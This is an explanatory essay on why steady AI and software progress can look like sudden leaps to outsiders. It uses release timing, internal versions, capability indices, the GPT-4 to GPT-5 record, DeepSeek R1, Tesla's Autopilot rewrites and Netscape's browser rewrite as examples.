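# Why gradual AI development can look like a sudden jump from outside

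## What do outsiders see of AI development?

AI companies improve their systems almost continuously, but the public can use only the versions they release. A product may therefore seem to stall for months and then improve suddenly, even though its developers report steady work throughout. Forecasters need to distinguish jumps caused by release timing from real acceleration, because only real acceleration calls for a new theory of progress.

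In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* (March 2024), Fridman asks Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether more leaps like ChatGPT are coming. Altman answers that to him "it all feels pretty continuous". Fridman replies that it does feel like leaps from outside, and Altman does not dispute this. He explains that OpenAI released GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4 one after another partly to avoid surprising people, and says that if people still see leaps, perhaps the company should release in smaller steps.

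He also repeats a remark by his colleague Ilya Sutskever that OpenAI multiplies some 200 medium-sized things together into one giant thing. For example, two hundred improvements of 1% each multiply to a little over sevenfold. A customer who has only the version before and the version after sees a single sevenfold jump, even though the engineers made it in 200 small steps.

None of this is a measurement. "Feels continuous" describes how an executive experiences his work, which might feel just as continuous during an acceleration. *Sam Altman is over GPT-4* (Morris, 2024) quotes another line from the interview, that GPT-4 "kind of sucks". Altman might have said this because he had seen its successor, or merely because he hoped to sell one.

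### The life of a version

A language model starts as small research experiments with data, designs and training methods. The developer uses the ideas that work in a long and expensive training run, then refines the result, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions and use tools. Outsiders see little of this unless the company publishes a paper or talks about it, which it has reasons not to do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early news of a training run among the things that could help a competitor.

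Once a model is good enough to be useful, the developer has an *internal version*, a working system that the public cannot use. *Internal deployment* is the use of a system for the developer's own work. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve the term for systems available only to the developer. Charnock and colleagues deliberately drop that condition, and their broader sense is better here because a company's engineers keep using a model after customers get it. Their examples come from the companies' own statements. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of that model's development. Such disclosures are scarce. Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

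The *freeze date* is the day the developer stops improving the version that later ships. Testing and launch preparation may continue for a good while afterwards, while the researchers can start work on the next version. The freeze date is perhaps the hardest date for outsiders to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public records of AI models, has columns in its table for publication and release dates but not for freeze dates.

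The next two events are the ones everybody notices, and many people confuse them. An *announcement* tells the world that a version exists, and a *release* is the day customers can first use it. Epoch's table gives OpenAI's model o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI may have kept improving o3 in between, so these dates don't establish when the model was frozen. The table also lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system published on 8 May 2026, as "Unreleased".

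Between a system's announcement and its general release, often only selected testers or customers have access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes release as a spectrum from staged access, through services that the developer hosts, to weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone may download. OpenAI's GPT-2 is the standard example of a staged release. Limited access leaves partial traces, such as the rows labelled "pre-release" for GPT-5.5 in Epoch's table. Even after general release, people can have a model without being able to use it. Commey's model includes a separate delay for this, which matters most when the weights are so large that few people own the machines to run them. A *deployment milestone* is a stated level of real use, such as a driverless taxi service open to the public, and it may come long after the software first works.

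Suppose a company freezes a version on 1 March, releases it on 1 June and releases the next one on 1 December. The *release lag*, from freeze to release, is three months. The *release interval*, from one release to the next, is six months. The *internal lead* is how many months of progress the best internal version is ahead of the best public one. If work continues steadily after 1 March, the internal lead is three months on 1 June and grows until the next release.

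A *rewrite* replaces a system's underlying design, and the developer builds it alongside the version that customers still use. The *frontier* is the best performance that any system has reached by a given date, and it needs to be specified as public or internal. A *nowcast* is an estimate of the present state from data that arrive late, such as an estimate of today's internal frontier from older public evidence.

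### Fast, continuous and visible

People who argue about sudden progress tend to mix up three properties. Progress is fast if a lot of it happens per year. It is continuous if no step is much larger than expected from the trend. It is visible if outsiders can follow the steps as they happen.

Gradual progress can look sudden because outsiders see it only at intervals, or because it is very fast. A national census taken every ten years, for example, records population growth in ten-year steps, even though births occur every year. Continuous progress can also be so fast that people experience it as a break. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses a feedback loop in which AI systems help to improve AI systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans in all areas, and AI Impacts is a research group that studies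 the future of AI.) Each step in the loop would be only a little faster than the last, so it would not strictly be a discontinuity, but with enough speed it would look much like one to the people living through it.

Altman's and Fridman's views are therefore compatible. Fridman himself suggests that OpenAI is "gradually going up an exponential slope." On that account, progress is fast and continuous, but Fridman doesn't see most of it.

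### How researchers score progress

Identifying a jump requires a scale. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, leaves little room to measure further progress once the best models get nearly everything right. According to Epoch AI, that typically happens within one to three years. Two measures are designed to cover a longer period.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gives each model one score. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of component benchmarks at 41; models that took some of the same tests link the tests into one scale, much as an examiner can compare students who sat different papers. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

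$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of the model (its ECI), $D_b$ the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha_b$ its slope, which governs how sharply scores rise as models get better. When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together and then stretches the scale so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

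A one-point increase in ECI doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in benchmark scores. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. It also isn't obvious that ten points represent the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

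The *time horizon* uses a more familiar unit. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, gave the same tasks to AI models, about eight attempts each, and fitted a curve for every model:

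$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the predicted success rate is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter and grows at about the same rate. The two measures are mathematically similar, but Epoch infers difficulty from how models score, while Kwa and colleagues base it on how long tasks take humans.

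People often misread the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running record kept by METR, where Kwa and colleagues did their work, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Estimates of long horizons are also less certain. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others, and since May 2026 its record has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

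Neither formula includes a date. People charting the scores usually use the release date, so improvements made over many months all appear on one day. In Epoch AI's list, the public frontier rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. It then rose by 16 points in under ten months, to OpenAI's o1 in December. The error bars on the early scores are several points wide, but the acceleration is clear enough. Altman gave his interview just as the faster rise began.

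People define "release date" differently. Kwa and colleagues use the day the developer first publicly announced the model. Taken literally, that puts o3 in December 2024 rather than April 2025. On a trend that doubles every 207 days, that 117-day shift changes the expected value by a factor of about 1.5. Outsiders must also wait for the developer before they can see METR's scores, because METR publishes a model's results only once the model is public. METR doesn't promise to cover every notable model.

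### What counts as a discontinuity

AI Impacts, which has collected cases from many technologies, defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past trends. Its size is the number of years of progress at the previous rate that the advance was worth, minus the years that actually passed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The increase of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

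AI Impacts subtracts the progress that past trends predicted for the time since the last advance. If nothing happens for a century and then the whole century's expected progress arrives at once, it counts no discontinuity. By the same measure, a developer that releases nothing for two years and then releases two years' worth of expected improvement can surprise outsiders without departing from the trend.

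A claim that AI jumped must also specify which quantity jumped. AI Impacts says that a complete definition of cotton ginned per day, for example, would include how the figure reaches the observer, such as through a source that one can find online within a day. In AI, the best performance available to the public and the best performance inside any company are different quantities, and one may jump while the other climbs smoothly.

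The thresholds suit AI less well. AI Impacts reports discontinuities equal to ten or more years of earlier progress, calls those of a hundred years large, and finds even the ten-year kind rare. Epoch estimates that the frontier has grown by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. Even at the 6 points a year it gives for models without long step-by-step reasoning, ten years of progress would be 60 points, while the entire rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 36. No jump in that period could come near the ten-year threshold, so it makes sense to keep measuring jumps against earlier progress but to count those worth months.

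A discontinuity also differs from an acceleration, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate. AI Impacts does not assume that growth will be faster after a single jump, but it starts a new trend after two jumps in a row.

A sudden step in a chart of AI progress has four possible causes. The interval between releases may have been long, so that ordinary improvements accumulated unseen. The developer may have finished a hidden rewrite, moving customers in one day from an old design that had stopped improving to a new one that had been improving for months. The measure may exaggerate a modest gain, as a benchmark does when small improvements in ability raise scores sharply. Or progress may really have accelerated, in which case the internal versions also improved faster, and correcting for release dates will not remove the acceleration.

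## How do spaced releases turn steady progress into steps?

Suppose a developer's best internal version improves at a constant rate $r$, and that the developer always ships the best version it had on the freeze date. The jump that customers see between two releases is then the rate times the time between the two freeze dates:

$$J = r\,(F_2 - F_1)$$

Outsiders usually know only the release dates $R$. With a release lag of $L$, the freeze date is $F = R - L$, which gives

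$$J = r\,\big[(R_2 - R_1) - (L_2 - L_1)\big]$$

The first difference is the release interval, and the second is the change in release lag. If a developer always takes six months from freeze to release, the second difference is zero, and the public sees the developer's true pace six months late. A change in the lag distorts the pace the public sees.

Let $r$ be 15 index points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 for the ECI frontier. The developer freezes one version on 1 January and releases it on 1 July. It freezes the next on 1 November and releases it on 1 January. The releases are six months apart, so an outsider expects a gain of 7.5 points. But the freeze dates are ten months apart, so the gain is 12.5 points. Dividing 12.5 points by half a year gives a rate of 25 points a year, although the researchers worked at the same pace throughout and the developer only cut the lag between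 freeze and release from six months to two.

A growing lag has the opposite effect. If it goes from two months to six, releases six months apart are separated by only two months of work, and the jump is 2.5 points. More careful testing can therefore make a company look as if it has run out of ideas.

Outsiders can't tell a shorter lag from faster progress using a single pair of releases, because both produce 12.5 points in six months. The next release can help distinguish them. If the lag stays at two months and $r$ is still 15, another six months brings 7.5 points, whereas a real acceleration to 25 a year brings 12.5 again. The lag can't fall below zero, so a company can't keep shortening it for long. If the lag falls by a total of four months over two years, the releases in those 24 months add 28 months of work, and the apparent rate is 17.5 points a year instead of 25.

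A jump in a measure that grows by doubling, such as the time horizon, is best measured as a ratio. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days. At that rate, six months of work multiplies the horizon by about 1.8, and ten months by about 2.8.

### Why uneven gaps mislead more

Between releases, the public version ages while the internal one improves. Over an interval of length $\Delta$ the age of the public version climbs from zero to $\Delta$, so it averages $\Delta/2$. Long intervals also take up more of the calendar, and a person who looks on a random day is more likely to land in one. Weighting each interval by its length gives the average time since the last release:

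$$\bar{A} = \frac{E[\Delta^2]}{2\,E[\Delta]}$$

Suppose two developers each release four times a year. The first releases every three months, so its public version is 1.5 months old on average. The second leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 9 months. Its average gap is also three months, but its public version is 3.5 months old on average, because the longest gap covers three quarters of the year. This average age is the mean of the squared gaps (21) divided by twice the mean gap (6). If both developers improve by 15 points a year, the second has made 4.4 points of progress since its latest release on average, compared with 1.9 for the first, before adding any release lag. If that lag is constant, the second developer's largest jump is 11.25 points, while the first's jumps are never larger than 3.75.

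The public frontier has had one such gap. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. No later model has led for 100 days. Using Epoch's dates, the formula gives an average age of about a month for the leading model from February 2024 to April 2026. Including GPT-4's lead more than doubles the average, to about two and a half months.

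### GPT-4 to GPT-5, with and without the steps between

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost 29 months after GPT-4. It scored 150.0 on the ECI, up 24.2 points from GPT-4's 125.8. Epoch AI estimates that METR's time horizon grew by a factor of 25 between the two models, compared with 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and finds both gains in line with the long-term trend. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* takes similar figures as a sign of a relative slowdown, but notes that GPT-5 had five months less in which to improve. Allowing for the shorter interval, the pace barely changed, from one doubling every six and a half months (a factor of 36 in 34 months) to one roughly every six and a quarter (a factor of 25 in 29 months).

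Many commentators were nevertheless disappointed. Obsolete cites headlines from New Scientist, which wrote of "modest gains", and the Financial Times, which asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Understanding AI quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus calling the release "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", but also Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calling it "phenomenal".

People who were disappointed by GPT-5 were mostly comparing it with models a few months old. The same 24 points look quite different if we include OpenAI's intermediate models. The table lists those that raised the company's best score, with Epoch's dates and scores.

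| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over previous row | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.8 | 392 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 7.8 | 122 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.2 | 96 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 120 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 113 |

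(An earlier GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, has no score. Neither, in the data used here, does o3-pro, which took the lead in June 2025, so the last step was really smaller than 2.9 points.)

GPT-5 itself contributed about an eighth of the climb. More than half came in two steps, in September and December 2024, when OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When GPT-5 came out, customers were already used to most of what separated it from GPT-4.

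Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes the disappointment to more frequent releases rather than a slowdown. Lambert made much the same point at the launch in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, writing that progress had felt slower for a while because it came in many smaller steps. But he also thought that a model that merely stayed on the trend line made the case for an exponential takeoff in ability harder to defend.

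An announcement can also make the later release less surprising. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford recalls that o3's results shocked people when OpenAI demonstrated the model in December 2024, but that the rollout was slow and underwhelming by comparison.

Names also affect how large a step looks. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have called o3 GPT-5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then have been 21 points, and the commentators might have written about a breakthrough, even though the models themselves would have been the same.

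GPT-5's gain over o3 looked disappointing beside the 24-point climb mostly because the two releases were only 113 days apart. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, that much time should bring 4.3 points, and the actual gain was 2.9. The shortfall of about 1.4 points is well within the error bars, since Epoch's interval for GPT-5 runs from 147.3 to 156.3 and the one for o3 from 144.4 to 153.0. Two other possible causes of the shortfall are still worth considering.

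The first is that OpenAI wasn't trying to release the most capable model it could. The jump formula holds only if a developer ships its best version, and Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Altman saying that "the main thing we pushed for" with GPT-5 was usefulness and affordability. Transformer adds that earlier leaps came from huge increases in computing power. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, said that compute for pretraining (the first and broadest phase of training, on large amounts of text) grew about a hundredfold with each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and confirmed that GPT-5 had no such increase. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used about three times GPT-4's training compute. Capability scores also don't include price. Obsolete calculates that processing a million tokens (words or parts of words) cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5.

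The second is that progress really had become harder. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport argues that after GPT-4 the companies got diminishing returns from larger models and more pretraining, so they turned to techniques that refine a finished model for particular kinds of task. They could still report improvements, but narrower ones. Epoch's table partly supports him. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, used about 18 times the training compute of GPT-4 but scored 137.6, five points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Evidently, increasing size alone was no longer the best way to improve a model.

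But the source of the gains can change without the gains shrinking, and the later scores are evidence against a general slowdown. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 154.7 in December 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.3 in April 2026. Scores rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. This weakens the headlines more than Newport's point about narrowness, because an index built from benchmarks can rise quickly when models improve only on the kinds of task that benchmarks cover.

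### One company's line and the whole field's

A chart of the public frontier is smoother than a chart of any one company's models because companies release at different times. If three equally good developers each improve by 15 points a year and release every six months, at evenly spaced times, each company's line rises in steps of 7.5 points. But a new leader appears every two months and is only 2.5 points better than the last. If all three launched on the same day, the frontier would also jump by 7.5 points.

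Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scored 144.9 in Epoch's table, up from the company's previous best of 136.3. Someone who followed only Google would have seen a leap of 8.7 points. But OpenAI's o1 already stood at 142.7, so the public frontier rose by only 2.2 points, and much of Google's apparent leap was catching up with OpenAI.

The size of such a step also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lambert remembers Gemini 2.5 Pro as the biggest step since GPT-4 Turbo on LMArena, a ranking that draws on users' votes.

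Epoch counts 17 models that took the lead on the ECI from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the record as showing that rivals needed a long time to match GPT-4, an outlier when it appeared, and that competition has since become much fiercer. It describes the newer jumps as faster but smaller.

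In many of the 17 changes, a company replaced its own leading model. OpenAI took the lead with o3 in April 2025 and then replaced its own leading model three times, with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, before Google's Gemini 3 Pro took over in November. So the frontier became smoother partly because rivals staggered their launches and partly because one company released more often. Rivals also sometimes launch on the same day. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and the two models scored within a third of a point of each other.

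Differences that small make the count of 17 less reliable than it sounds. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the error bars overlap, and it recalculates old scores as new benchmarks come in. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch's table of leaders puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. A stricter rule would give fewer changes and somewhat longer leads, but none close to the year that GPT-4 led.

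Competition may also have shortened the release lag. Obsolete says that ChatGPT launched in late 2022 on technology that was nearly a year old, and that after GPT-4 companies began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them. If so, the jump formula implies that some of the public rise in 2024 was a one-off gain from shrinking lags. Estimating the size of that gain requires freeze dates, which outsiders mostly don't have.

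### How often the observer looks

Frequent releases make progress look gradual only to people who notice them. Someone who checks once a year sees a year's progress at once, whether developers released two models in that time or twenty.

The pace of progress also depends on the date of the check, even when people read the same record correctly. A person who looks at the public frontier every 1 January finds 125.8 in 2024, 142.7 in 2025 and 154.7 in 2026. To this person, 2024 was the faster year, with a gain of 17 points compared with 12 in 2025. A person who looks every 1 July finds 125.8 in 2023 and 130.0 in 2024, and concludes that AI has nearly stopped improving. A year later, the score is at least 147.1.

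Most ChatGPT users were infrequent observers of this kind. Fortune (2025) described GPT-5 as the first reasoning model that OpenAI gave its free users. Willison (2025) quotes Altman as saying, a few days after the launch, that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Before the launch, then, even most paying customers were not using the models that formed the steps between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a typical day. They could have chosen these models from a menu, and Willison takes the figures as a sign of how few did.

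Wildeford called GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". For a free user who had stayed with GPT-4o, the new best score was about 21 points above the old one. That gap overstates the change in everyday use, because Epoch tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while ChatGPT sent most questions to a faster model.

### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. According to Obsolete, R1 triggered a trillion-dollar selloff of technology shares. Yet it did not surpass the best public models. It scores 139.7 on the ECI, three points below the version of o1 that OpenAI had released a month earlier. The error bars overlap, and Epoch AI describes the two models as matching in performance. OpenAI's first reasoning models had been public since September 2024.

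R1 also surprised people because DeepSeek seemed to have made it so cheaply, but the evidence for that had been public for weeks. On 26 December, DeepSeek had released V3, the base model for R1. V3 was the best openly available pretrained model of its time, by Epoch's account, and had needed a tenth of the computing power of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. Three days before R1 appeared, Epoch published an explanation of how DeepSeek had done it. One technique shrinks the memory that the model needs for earlier text, another uses only part of the network for each word, and a third trains the model to predict several words ahead. Far fewer people paid attention to V3 or Epoch's explanation than to R1.

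How big a jump R1 seemed to be therefore depended on when someone had last checked. Someone comparing it with Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, saw a jump of 10.7 points, although 4 of those had already come with V3. Someone who had tried V3 in December saw a jump of 6.7 points.

Inattention can't explain all of the reaction, however. A gain of 6.7 points in 25 days is more than five months of progress at 15 points a year. It came from training in step-by-step reasoning, which had given OpenAI a similar gain four months earlier. For many people, R1 was also the first evidence that a company outside the United States could come so close to o1, and at low cost. Investors had reason to care about that even if they knew exactly where R1 ranked. But the news about efficient training was about a month old when the shares fell.

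## What happens during a rewrite that customers cannot see?

A developer usually improves one system continuously and releases it at intervals, but during a rewrite it has two. Customers keep using the old one, which gets little attention because most of the engineers are building its replacement. The replacement starts out worse because it lacks the old system's years of fixes. It gradually catches up, and the developer releases it only once it is clearly better.

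Suppose the old product scores 50 on some scale and stays there. The new system starts at 20 and gains 5 points a month, so it matches the old product in month six. The developer wants a clear improvement before it asks customers to switch, so it releases the new system in month ten, at 70. Customers see no change for ten months and then a jump of 20 points, even though the new system improved steadily the whole time.

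More generally, let the old product stand at $O$, let the new one start at $S$ and gain $g$ points a month, and let the developer wait until the new one is ahead by a margin $m$. The time to release is then

$$T = \frac{(O - S) + m}{g}$$

and the leap that customers see is simply $m$. It doesn't depend on $g$ at all. A team working at half the speed would need 20 months and would still deliver a leap of 20 points. Dividing the leap by the length of the silence doesn't recover the pace either. Twenty points in ten months is 2 points a month, less than half of what the engineers achieved, because they spent the first six months getting back to 50.

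For those six months, the best working version inside the company is still the one customers already have, so the internal lead is zero. The lead starts to grow in month six and reaches 20 points, or four months of progress, just before the release.

Real products don't have a single score, though, so a new system can be better overall but worse at particular things. People who rely on those things will experience the release as a step backwards. Tesla's customers have experienced both improvements and setbacks.

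### Tesla's rewrites of 2018 and 2020

Tesla's driver-assistance software is called Autopilot. The company also sells a more ambitious package, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires an attentive driver despite its name. Cars receive new versions over the internet, so a rewrite can change overnight how a car drives.

Early in 2018 Tesla told shareholders that it had completed "an extensive overhaul of the underlying architecture of our software". In February Elon Musk, its chief executive, predicted that progress would not seem like much for a while, "and suddenly wow". In March, owners received an update that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, described as a fairly extensive rewrite. Teslarati's *Tesla’s latest Autopilot rewrite is getting rave reviews from owners* collected their reactions. Owners said that cars that used to bounce from side to side in the lane now held their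 line, and that jerky lane changes had become smooth. Teslarati covers Tesla with some enthusiasm and offered no measurements, but these owners evidently noticed a sudden improvement.

At Tesla's Battery Day in September 2020, Musk said that about a couple of years earlier Autopilot had been stuck in a "local maximum" (transcribed by Rev, 2020). It was still improving, but more and more slowly. In mathematics, a local maximum is like the top of a small hill, where every step leads down even if there is a mountain nearby. That would be roughly 2018, the year of the update that had pleased owners. Tesla's engineers responded by rewriting all of the driving software, along with the software for labelling its training data.

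Labelling means marking the cars, lanes and signs in recorded images so that a neural network can learn to recognise them. Tesla's labellers had worked on single images from a car's eight cameras, with different people labelling them at different times. They made many errors and sometimes couldn't tell what they were looking at. The new tools let them label a whole stretch of video from all the cameras at once. According to *Timestamped Guide To Part 2 Of Elon Musk Interview* (Fosse, 2020), this made labelling 100 to 1,000 times as efficient, because one label now covered many images.

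The software in the car changed in a similar way, as Musk explained on an earnings call on 22 July 2020. He described the old system as working in "two and a half D" (Rev, *Tesla Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript*). It recognised objects in separate pictures and connected one moment with the next only loosely. The new system used video, in three dimensions plus time. If a van briefly hides a cyclist, software that follows the whole scene can estimate where the cyclist will reappear, instead of losing the cyclist as software that treats each picture separately would.

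Musk said on the call that this change had been under way for some time but had not really reached anyone in the production fleet. He said that once it did, the car would "seem to have just like a giant improvement". He was already driving a test build that he said could almost take him from home to work without intervention.

Outsiders had known about the rewrite since January, when Musk called it almost complete. Fosse, a software developer, concluded that it had probably set Tesla back by close to a year. The engineers would have to retest everything connected to the new system and perhaps redesign some of it. They would also have to retrain the network to fix known problems that they could once have fixed with a few lines of handwritten code. Both are good reasons for a replacement to start out worse than the old system. Musk wrote in early July that "pretty much everything had to be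 rewritten", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Says New Tesla Autopilot Software Stack Probably Releasable* (2020).

The old version still improved a little in the meantime. Tesla had made it respond to traffic lights and stop signs in the spring, and a later update added recognition of speed limit signs. An owner asked whether that update also contained the rewrite in "shadow mode", in which software runs in the background without steering the car. Musk replied "Not yet".

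In mid-August, Musk announced that the improvement to FSD would come as "a quantum leap, because it's a fundamental architectural rewrite, not an incremental tweak". In the same post, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving is going to have ‘quantum leap’ w/ new rewrite*, he promised a limited public release in six to ten weeks. Tesla met that schedule, releasing a beta version to a small group of owners on 20 October. On the next earnings call, according to Rev's *Tesla, Inc. TSLA Q3 FY20 Earnings Call* (2020), Musk said that the company was starting "very slow and very cautiously".

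CNN (2020) watched hours of the testers' videos and described the testers' first impressions as mixed. Testers said the software was significantly better than the last version of Autopilot they had used. A passenger was amazed when a car entered a roundabout and took the correct exit. But cars also appeared to run red lights, turned from the wrong lane and nearly rear-ended a parked car. The Drive's *Tesla Owner Videos Show ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Has a Long Way* describes cars swerving in traffic and stopping in the middle of a turn. One tester, Brandon McGowen, received an improved version within days and praised how natural it felt. Less than six minutes later in the same video, he had to grab the wheel to keep the car on the road.

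So the testers did see a leap, mainly in what the car would attempt. Some of the failures happened in situations that the old software had left to the driver, so they aren't evidence that the new software was worse. But they do show that Tesla, unlike the developer in the example, didn't wait until its system was clearly better in every respect. It could release early because the testers were few and had agreed to supervise the car. *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving* puts their number at about 2,000 before Tesla opened the beta to owners with high safety scores. Everyone else still had the old software in October 2020 and saw the leap later, after the testers had reported many of the errors.

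### Versions 12 and 14.3

With version 12, Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a neural network that learned the task end to end, from camera images to steering and braking, but at first only for city streets. On an earnings call in July 2024 (AllMind, *Q2 2024 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*), Musk admitted that the highway software was "pretty old" and that the problems people encountered were often on the highway. He said version 12.5 would merge the city and highway software. Until then, the same car ran the new system in the city and the old one on highways, so customers who drove mainly on highways were still waiting for the improvement.

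Musk expected 12.5 to bring "step-change improvements", and the first reactions were favourable. CleanTechnica's *More “See-Saw Effect” with Tesla FSD 12.5.3* (2024) later described a reader's complaint that version 12.5.3 was much worse than 12.5.2. The reader said it could no longer handle highway entrances and exits, and hesitated so long on entrances that other drivers honked. One person's experience of a minor update can't establish how 12.5 performed in general. It also can't show how the merger went, because Tesla brought the new network to highways only in a later update. Owners of cars with older hardware saw no change at first because Tesla delayed their update.

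In version 14.3, from April 2026, Tesla rewrote the compiler, which translates the neural network into instructions for the car's chip, and the runtime, which carries them out. It used MLIR, an open-source toolkit for building compilers, and claimed a 20% faster reaction time. EVXL's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) v14.3 Arrives With a Rewritten AI Compiler* (2026) notes that Tesla did not specify which earlier version it was comparing with, and that nobody had independently verified the figure. Tesla also didn't give the actual reaction time. If it had been 0.3 seconds, a 20% cut would save 0.06 seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 1.8 metres. That could matter in an emergency but would be hard to notice on most drives.

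Chris Lattner, who created MLIR and briefly ran the Autopilot software team, suggested that the MLIR rewrite could be the breakthrough FSD needed. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* treats it more cautiously, as a gain in speed rather than a jump in capability, with the same network making the same decisions sooner.

Users nevertheless reported more than a small change. *Compilation of Tesla FSD V14.3 first drives with "inhuman" reaction times* (Alvarez, 2026) describes noticeably faster reactions and smoother driving. The compiler may not explain these improvements, because Tesla also upgraded the network's vision component and part of its training in the same release. Some of the improvement may also have been recovery from problems in the previous version. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 launching this week* reports that the latest 14.2 update had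 introduced erratic turn signals and often ignored the planned route.

Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14.3.1 (2026.2.9.7)* reported both improvements and regressions in 14.3.1, the follow-up to 14.3. Some owners saw their cars take unprotected left turns too wide, while a well-known tester saw no such problem on a difficult left turn in Florida. Musk had earlier described 14.3 as the version in which "the last big piece of the puzzle finally lands", but eight days after 14.3.1 was released, only about 1% of the North American fleet had received it.

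### Netscape's customers did not wait

Unlike Tesla's owners, who can't easily install another company's driving software, customers of Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, could switch in an afternoon. Netscape released version 4.0 in 1997 and then decided to rewrite the code from scratch. The next major version, 6.0, didn't reach its first public beta until April 2000, and Netscape's market share plummeted in the meantime. On his site Joel on Software (2000), the programmer Joel Spolsky called the decision to rewrite the "single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". In an open letter that July, The Web Standards Project (2000) complained that Microsoft had released three browsers in two years while Netscape had released none.

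We can add a rival to the example, in the role of Microsoft, that also starts at 50 but gains 3 points a month. When the rewritten product comes out at 70 in month ten, the rival is at 80. The developer's customers see a leap of 20 points, but anyone comparing the two products would choose the rival's. The new system improves faster throughout, but it doesn't catch up until month fifteen. If it gained less than 3 points a month, it would never catch up.

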